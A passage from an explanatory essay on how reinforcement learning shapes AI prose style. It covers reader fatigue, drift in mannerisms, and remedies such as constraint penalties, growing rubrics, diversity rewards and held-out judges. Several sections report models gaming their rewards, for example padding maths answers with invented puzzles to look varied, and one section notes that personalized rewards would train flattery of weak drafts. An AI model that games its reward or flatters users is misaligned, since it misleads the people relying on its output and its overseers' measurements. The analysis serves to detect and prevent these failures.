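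Meskin and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure can serve as a rough test of quality, since people like bad art less as they see more of it. Two painters are too few to establish this. Kinkade's pictures differ from Millais's in brightness, subject and period as well as in quality, and any of these might affect how quickly people tire of them. The researchers also considered using the contemporary painter Armen Eloyan as an example of bad art, but dropped the idea when they came to like his paintings more over time. If researchers choose their examples of bad art this way, the test will seem to work whether or not it does.

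Cutting's students saw a picture at most four times in class, but a regular chatbot user may see the same phrase hundreds of times. These experiments don't show whether people who at first like a phrase more as they see it more often would later tire of it.

### A small model of prevalence

A reward model lacks most of this information. It gives a text the same score no matter how many similar texts its readers have recently seen, so it keeps rewarding a device after readers have tired of it. A simple model shows how large this effect can be.

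Suppose 5% of stories end with a surprising last line, and the reward for such an ending, compared with an ordinary one, is

reward = 1 − 5q

Here q is the share of recent stories that have the ending. Readers like the ending when it is rare, are indifferent when it appears in 20% of stories, and dislike it when it is more common. For simplicity, all the stories come from one model. A developer trains the model in rounds with β = 1 and uses each round's policy as the next reference model, so each point of reward multiplies the odds of the ending by about 2.7.

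Because q was 5% at the start, a reward model trained then would learn a reward of 0.75 and keep it. The table compares this fixed reward with one that follows readers' current reaction and one that follows their reaction two rounds earlier.

| Round | Fixed reward | Current reaction | Reaction from two rounds earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 69% | 20% | 46% |
| 10 | 99% | 20% | 3% |
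| 15 | More than 99.9% | 20% | 51% |
| 20 | More than 99.9% | 20% | 2% |

With the fixed reward, nearly every story eventually has the surprising ending, and it no longer surprises anyone. If the reward follows readers' current reaction, the ending settles at 20% of stories. If the reward lags that reaction by two rounds, the ending keeps going in and out of fashion, because the reward is still positive after readers have tired of the ending and still negative after it has become rare.

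Such delays are hard to avoid because collecting people's choices, training a model and releasing it all take time. A developer who retrained the reward model regularly could therefore replace saturation with a series of fads. The cycles also depend on how strongly readers react. If they reacted half as strongly, with a reward of 0.5 − 2.5q, the swings would die out and the share would settle at 20% even with the two-round delay.

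In reality, readers also see text from people and from other models. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the marketing firm Graphite estimates that AI has written about half of new English-language online articles since early 2025. If one model wrote half of everything people read, and people used the surprising ending in 5% of their own stories, readers would become indifferent to it only when the model used it in 35% of its stories. But if several companies' models adopted the same ending, readers would tire of it sooner, and no company could predict this from its own model's outputs alone.

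### How AI mannerisms change

AI prose has had its own series of mannerisms, often called tells because they help readers recognize it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that versions of ChatGPT used "tapestry" and "camaraderie" about 150 times as often as people writing in the same genre. Other well-known tells include "delve" and frequent em dashes.

*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) looked at how such habits change between versions. The study comes from Graphite, which sells services to make companies more visible in search engines and AI answers, but its data are public. It compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 that nine models wrote on the same topics, and looked for words and phrases the models used disproportionately often.

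In the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, the average strength of 11 well-known tells of AI writing fell by 21% to 50%, and GPT-6 Astra used such tells 29% less often than human writers did. But the models had other strong habits. Astra used corrections such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as people did, and Claude Opus 5 used "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often.

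Tells also changed quickly within a model family. GPT-6 Astra had about 3,700, slightly more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 45% of the tells found in either model appeared in both. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, while Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Newer models were not consistently closer to human writing. In overall word choice, Claude Opus 5 was closer to it than Claude Opus 4, but Astra was further from it than GPT-4.1.

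The number of tells is hard to interpret without knowing how many the same method finds in the work of a single author or newspaper, since any of them would also use some phrases unusually often. The changes between versions are more informative because they show that removing familiar tells has not removed the general tendency to overuse some phrases.

Em dash use shows how much developers can change a model's writing habits. For *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had twelve models write essays on ten everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, and two Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2. Druck later found that GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people had before ChatGPT. The two studies compared models with different kinds of human writing, but OpenAI's models seem to have gone from well above the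 human rate to well below it.

Freeburg suggests that em dashes come from markdown, the plain-text symbols for headings, lists and other formatting that are common in training data. When told to avoid such formatting, nearly all the models stopped using it, but GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words. This is compatible with the theory, but it could also mean that the model treated em dashes as ordinary punctuation. There is better evidence that later training affects em dash use. The base version of one Llama model used about 0.5 em dashes per 1,000 words, and the version trained to follow instructions used none.

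This turnover has different causes from human fashion. Parents drop a name because they have grown wary of it, but a model's habits can change because a developer removed them or because new training data happened to favour others. Freeburg cites OpenAI's Sam Altman's public statement that the company had adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes in response to users' preferences. It is unclear whether anyone intended most of the other changes.

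### Tired readers or worse prose

Many people say they dislike AI writing. One explanation is that they are tired of its mannerisms and would have liked the same sentences if they had seen them only once. Another is that the prose is worse, and readers have gradually learned to notice its faults.

The fatigue explanation is plausible for individual habits. One of Freeburg's eight human essays had 17.1 em dashes per 1,000 words, far more than GPT-4.1 used, so an essay with many em dashes can still be publishable. OpenAI's goblins also became annoying through repetition. But fatigue can't explain why four stacked nouns are hard to follow on a first reading, or why a paragraph that makes no clear point seems empty.

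Chakrabarty and colleagues found that trained writers disliked AI passages more than general readers did, which fits both explanations. The writers may have noticed real faults, or they may have read more AI prose and grown tired of it. They changed their minds after the model was trained on admired authors, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, because the training may have improved the prose as well as removing the familiar style.

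People can learn to recognize AI prose by using language models often. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five people who often used language models for writing tried to identify AI articles without training or feedback. Their majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles. The result suggests a way to separate the effects of exposure from those of literary training, though recognizing a style isn't the same as disliking it.

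Researchers could recruit four groups of readers, one for each combination of literary training or none and long or little experience of AI prose. If fatigue is the cause, readers with long experience of AI prose should dislike it more, whatever their training. If the prose is worse in ways that skilled readers can detect, trained readers should dislike it even if they have seen little of it. Readers who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, so a better study would randomly assign people to read AI or human prose for several months.

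In a second test, researchers would save texts from a new model and human texts from the same date, then show both to similar groups of readers every year. If readers liked the AI texts at first but increasingly preferred the human ones, fatigue would be the likely reason. A steady preference for the human texts from the start would suggest a lasting difference in quality. Researchers could also replace each overused phrase with an unfamiliar equivalent and leave the rest unchanged. If readers still disliked the text, the phrases would not be the main problem.

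The results might well be mixed. If Meskin and colleagues are right that bad art wears out faster than good art, fatigue is partly evidence of poor quality. To measure this, the experiment should also repeat a distinctive phrase from an admired human author equally often. Readers would probably tire of both phrases, but comparing how quickly they tired of each would help show how much of the fatigue reflects poor quality.

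If readers are merely tired of a model's habits, a developer could vary them or track how common they have become. If the prose is worse, new mannerisms would only hide the problem for a while. Druck's phrase frequencies show that the mannerisms changed, but not whether readers thought the newer prose was better.

### When a change of style is drift

An unplanned change in a model's style isn't necessarily bad, since most human fashions were unplanned too. But human fashions usually leave people some choice. When short sentences become popular, some authors keep writing long ones, and readers who prefer those can still find them. When a company updates a popular chatbot, its style can change for hundreds of millions of people at once, and the old version may soon disappear.

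Asking regular users whether they like the new style is useful but may not show whether the style has improved. If exposure makes people like what they see, regular users may approve of almost any gradual change. Readers who have seen little of the model's prose are a better outside check. They could compare old and new outputs without knowing which are which, as long as topics or references don't reveal when the texts were written.

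This test could be applied to the earlier example of a self-rewarding model whose sentences kept getting shorter. If fresh readers preferred the shorter sentences, the change would be an unintended improvement. If they had no preference, it would help to check recent books by authors who don't use AI. Shorter sentences there too would suggest that the model's change reflected a wider shift in taste, perhaps through newer training data. If only the model's sentences had become shorter, the change would look like drift.

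A developer can also change a model's style because users ask for it, as OpenAI did with em dashes. This isn't drift, because the developer chose the change in response to people outside the loop. It can still go too far. Users can complain that a model uses too many em dashes without specifying how many it should use, and a developer who keeps penalizing em dashes after the complaints stop could end up with a model that uses them far less often than people do.

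## How well the remedies work

Penalizing em dashes removes one habit but leaves the training that produced it in place. Researchers have also tried to change that training by making scores harder to exploit, rewarding variety, or keeping the judge up to date. They have tested few of these remedies on human readers.

### Making a score harder to exploit

A model that learns only from a writing score may ignore the request, as with the advertising slogan that broke the rules and still scored higher. The simplest fix is to average the writing score with a pass or fail for following instructions, but a fixed average may punish a violation too little for one request and too much for another. Liao and colleagues therefore calculate a new penalty for each group of texts. Their method, RLMR (reinforcement learning with mixed rewards), has a second model check whether each text meets every stated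 constraint. Texts that fail lose δ points:

δ = (n × r_max + n × γ − S) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of texts in the group, k is the number that fail, r_max is the highest score among the failures, and S is the sum of all the scores. The penalty is the smallest that puts every failing text at least γ points below the group's new average. The training algorithm, GRPO, makes below-average texts less likely, so it always makes failing texts less likely.

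Suppose three slogans score 9, 8 and 3, and the first breaks a rule. With γ = 1, the penalty is (27 + 3 − 20) / 2 = 5. The penalty lowers the first slogan's score to 4 and the average to 5, so only the second slogan becomes more likely.

With Qwen2.5-32B, RLMR scored 7.93 on a writing benchmark judged by Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 7.13 for the fixed average and 6.14 before training. Accuracy on a rule-based test of following instructions rose from 83.4% to 86.7%. The human results are less clear. On 200 requests, people preferred RLMR outright to training on the writing score alone 45.5% of the time, and to the fixed average 33.5% of the time. The abstract reports a 72.75% win rate, which would match the 45.5% if every other comparison was a tie counted as half a win.

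The method is expensive because it used 200,000 pairs labelled by people for the writing score and a model with 72 billion parameters to check the constraints. It also checks only the constraints stated in the request, so if a user asks for a story without giving any, every text passes and the policy can exploit the writing score as before.

### Changing the rubric during training

Motwani and colleagues tried to change the reward before the policy could exploit it. They first trained models on one criterion at a time, such as the coherence of the plot. Results on that criterion kept improving, but the stories' overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. Their method, Rubric Curriculum RL, therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones split the rest equally, so with five criteria each earlier one counts for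 12.5%.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained Qwen3-4B's stories to the untrained version's 70.5% of the time. This is better human evidence than most remedies have. But the annotators didn't see stories from a model trained with a fixed rubric, so their choices don't show what changing the rubric added. For that, we have only GPT-5.2's verdicts in the table. The win rates are against the untrained model, which scored 77.0 on the last benchmark.

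| Training | FictionBench wins | Creative Writing v3 wins | LechMazur score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, each story scored alone | 57.5% | 61.1% | 80.3 |
| Fixed rubric, stories compared in pairs | 69.6% | 68.2% | 82.0 |
| Growing rubric, each story scored alone | 55.7% | 61.4% | 79.6 |
| Growing rubric, stories compared in pairs | 73.9% | 69.3% | 80.9 |
| The same with a KL penalty | 50.5% | 55.0% | 78.6 |

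Most of the gain came from comparing stories in pairs, as Writing-Zero also does. The growing rubric added a few points on one benchmark, added almost nothing on the second, and scored below the fixed rubric on the third. Its clearer benefit was keeping training useful for longer. The win rate on FictionBench was still rising after 1,000 steps, whereas it levelled off within a few hundred when training used a fixed rubric and scored stories separately. The policy also kept 93% of its original entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its next word is, compared with 73% for that fixed-rubric version. However, entropy doesn't measure whether the stories share a plot.

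The result also depends on the judge. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's stories in 59.2% of pairs, but gave them a slightly lower average rubric score than the untrained model's stories (40.0 against 40.8).

Comparing eight stories in pairs takes 28 comparisons per criterion, so each prompt needs 364 when all 13 criteria are in use. A tournament would need fewer. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, and if it favors long stories under every criterion, adding criteria won't correct that. The target also becomes fixed again once all the criteria have been added.

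Motwani and colleagues also prove a result that explains why a loop needs variety to keep improving. If a judge picks the better of two stories, the expected gain over picking at random is

gain = average difference in quality × (judge's accuracy − 1/2)

where accuracy counts for more on pairs that differ more. If two stories typically differ by 10 points and the judge is right 70% of the time, choosing gains 2 points. If the policy writes the same story every time, even a perfect judge gains nothing.

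### Paying for variety

The obvious remedy for sameness is to reward varied outputs, but a model can earn that reward with useless variation. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, trained a model on school mathematics with one reward for a correct final answer and another for variety. The model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text, which made its responses differ without putting the correct answer at risk. In one response, it worked out how many coins a girl had and then started on a puzzle about powers of five.

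One attempted remedy multiplied the variety reward by the response's similarity to the question. The model still padded its response by answering a question about Bobby's lunch breaks and then inventing another about the diet of Bobby's dog. The padding stopped only when a reward model scored the whole response instead of the final answer.

The choice of diversity measure also matters. When researchers asked a model 100 times to recommend a city, the model with ordinary training answered Tokyo 97 times. Training that rewarded the average distance between pairs of answers led to four cities, two of which made up 85% of the answers, because the average can be high even when the answers form two tight clusters. The researchers' own measure treats each answer as a vector and rewards the volume that the vectors span, which is near zero if any two are nearly the same. It led to eleven cities, although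 Budapest still came up 45 times. The extra calculation lengthened training steps by about 7% for story writing and hardly at all for other tasks. In a small check, people rated the method's outputs as more varied on 17 of 18 prompts, but they were not asked which outputs were better.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) pays for difference only above a quality threshold. The model writes six responses to each prompt, under the instructions "You are role 1" to "You are role 6", and each response earns

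reward = λ₁ × quality + λ₂ × g × d − penalties

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are constants. The distance d compares a response with the most similar of the other five, so one eccentric response can't earn variety rewards for five near-copies. The gate g is 1 if a reward model's score for the response reaches the threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. The threshold depends on the scores of five responses from the original model to the same prompt:

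τ = lowest + α × (highest − average)

If those scores range from 2 to 6 with an average of 4, and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3. A story of random words would differ from everything else but receive no reward for the difference. The quality term levels off well above the threshold, which limits the gain from pushing the score higher. The penalties cover excessive length, switching languages and faulty formatting.

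The trained Qwen3-8B produced 40 different shades of blue across 100 requests for one, compared with 18 before training. On open-ended requests, the average distance in meaning between responses rose from 0.13 to 0.48, while the best rival training method reached 0.27. Without the role instruction, average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. All of these measurements were automatic and involved no human readers.

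The threshold did not always protect quality. When the model reasoned before answering, its variety on another benchmark tripled, but its quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. One prompt requested a well-received book that often appears in top book lists. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The trained model named six different books, but four had "night" in the title, and one of those, the thriller *The Night Fire*, is a doubtful answer.

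A version based on another model, GLM-4-9B, learned to open with needless phrases such as "As a model", which the reward model did not penalize. Removing them raised its quality score from about 2.7 to 3.3, still well below the 4.1 it had before training. A gate can only keep out faults that the quality score detects. Verbalized sampling takes much less compute because it needs no training, and a developer could use both.

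### Matching the variety of human answers

Skobelev and colleagues use no variety reward, so there is none for the policy to exploit. They train the model to imitate a sample of human answers, and prove that

|human match rate − model match rate| ≤ √KL(human ‖ model)

The match rate is the chance that two answers to the same prompt agree. The KL divergence here runs from the human distribution to the model's, so it is large when the model rarely gives answers that people often give. If people's jokes match 38% of the time and the divergence is 0.01, the model's jokes must match between 28% and 48% of the time.

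A model can have the same match rate as people, meaning the same chance that two answers are identical, without giving each answer as often as people do. If people tell three jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, a model that tells them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time has the same match rate but favours the joke people tell least. The evidence comes from comparing models directly with human survey answers and programs, so it doesn't depend on a judge, but it doesn't cover prose. Extending it to fiction would require many human stories for each of many prompts.

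### Separate rewards for separate tastes

A reward model can take a description of the reader's taste, u, as an extra input, so that the score becomes r(x, y, u). A developer can set u for a whole group, such as poets, or infer it from one person's earlier choices, as variational preference learning does.

The photograph ratings suggest that a perfect score for average taste would match about 72% of a person's choices. By the same formula, a perfect score for that person's own stable taste would match about 89%. Scoring by personal taste could therefore gain at most about 17 points in theory, and a trained model would gain less because it has to learn each person's taste from limited data.

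If readers fall into a few known groups, the model needs little data from each new reader. In the earlier example of readers who choose either ornate or plain prose 80% of the time, three choices of the same style identify the reader's group with 98% certainty. But the developer must first discover the groups, and the groups don't capture much of what is particular to each reader's taste. Learning an individual's taste in detail takes longer. If a pair of short stories takes ten minutes to read, 50 comparisons take more than eight hours.

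Personal rewards can also encourage flattery. Opposite political preferences tend to cancel in a shared score, as opposite tastes in prose do, but a personal score would reward telling each reader what they already believe. It may also come to reward praise for the user's own drafts. If praise adds 0.5 points to the score and β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of praise by about 148, even when the draft is weak.

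The user's ratings won't reveal that the model has become too flattering, because the user enjoys the praise. A developer could personalize only style and subject matter, and use a reward shared across users for accuracy and criticism. An outside reader could then check whether the model still points out a draft's faults.

### Keeping the judge up to date

Chen and Pan retrained an image judge on its own labels, but it soon went out of date again. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) instead get the new labels from people in *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*. Their models drive cars or guide robots, and a judge scores both the models' written reasoning and their planned actions.

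The system also tests each new policy on a fixed set of scenes with human reference answers. It calls for human labels when progress on this set stalls, or when the change in the judge's reward no longer matches the change on the fixed set. For example, it is a warning if the reward rises by 5 points but the fixed set's score rises by only 1. People then label outputs from the newest policy, chosen because the judge's scores are uncertain or inconsistent or because a mistake would matter a lot. The system keeps the old labels so that fixing new mistakes doesn't bring back old ones.

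The score for driving reasoning was 60.6 before training, 67.3 after training with the first version of the judge and 71.6 with the third. Every policy started from the same model and had the same training budget, so longer training can't explain the difference. A separate judge model gave these scores, using the human references. The average error of the planned path, a more independent measure, changed only slightly, from 2.14 metres before training to 2.18 with the first judge and 2.12 with the third.

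In matters of taste, labelling only the cases where the judge is uncertain would miss its confident mistakes, and a judge that approves everything may never be uncertain. Labelling a random sample would help. If the judge is confidently wrong about 5% of outputs, 100 random labels will almost certainly include some of those mistakes.

The second problem is that Zhou and colleagues let experts revise their own labels after reading the AI's explanations. This makes sense if the experts and the AI are looking for the same physical facts. With stories, readers might adopt the judge's taste, and agreement would rise while the standard drifted. Some raters should therefore never see the explanations. Stable labels for 100 pairs would also take 2,400 judgements in every round, at the earlier estimate of 24 general readers per pair.

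### Human work as the standard

If nobody can say what makes a story good, a developer could reward stories that a judge can't tell from human ones. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) tests a related idea by training a small model to pass as a larger one. The larger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, reads each answer and estimates the probability p that it wrote the answer. The small model receives log p as its reward and is never shown a correct answer or told whether its own is correct.

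The small model's accuracy still rose by 5.4 to 13.0 percentage points on four kinds of task, including mathematics and programming. Correct answers apparently looked more like the larger model's work than incorrect ones did. The gains were measured with answer keys and automatic checks, so they don't depend on a judge's opinion.

There is less evidence that imitating people works. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which a model learned to imitate particular users well enough to fool both people and other models. But a model can pass as a person without writing well. For example, it might add spelling mistakes or avoid em dashes if the judge relies on such clues. The standard also depends on which human texts are used, since a model that passes for a Reddit user may not pass for a prize-winning novelist.

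This reward can also reduce variety. If the judge gives story A a 60% chance of being human-written and story B a 50% chance, their rewards differ by only 0.18, but with β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of generating A rather than B by about 6.

### What to measure in each round

Because a policy can exploit any of these rewards, a developer also needs measurements that are not used in training. Most of these measurements need only a few hundred fixed prompts, kept out of the training data.

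The most important remedy is a blind comparison in which human readers judge the new outputs against those of both the original model and the previous round. Small losses are easy to miss from one round to the next. If each version wins 49% of comparisons with the one before, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the twentieth will win only 31% against the original. Detecting a true win rate of 60% takes about 200 independent comparisons, and detecting 55% takes about 800, at the usual 95% confidence and 80% power. The developer should report ties and losses as well as wins, and include some readers who have seen little of the model's prose.

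A held-out judge can check far more outputs between these human tests. It should come from a different model family and work without the training rubric. If the training reward rises while the held-out score stays flat or falls, reward hacking is the likely cause. The developer shouldn't use this judge to select the final model and then quote its score as evidence, because selection inflates the score, as it does in self-critique.

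To measure variety, the developer can generate 100 outputs for each of several prompts and calculate how often two of them share a plot, a character's name or a central image. Human texts written for the same prompts show how much repetition is normal. Counting distinct words isn't enough, as the Olmo 3 models showed.

Finally, a program can count every short phrase and list those whose use has grown most since the first round. A list of known mannerisms would have missed the goblins. Rare phrases need large samples. If the program tracks 10,000 phrases, it needs roughly 100,000 outputs from each round to detect that one has doubled from 1 to 2 uses per 1,000 outputs without raising many false alarms. The developer can then check, as OpenAI did, whether outputs containing the phrase earn more reward. If they don't, the developer can next check the model-written text in the training data.
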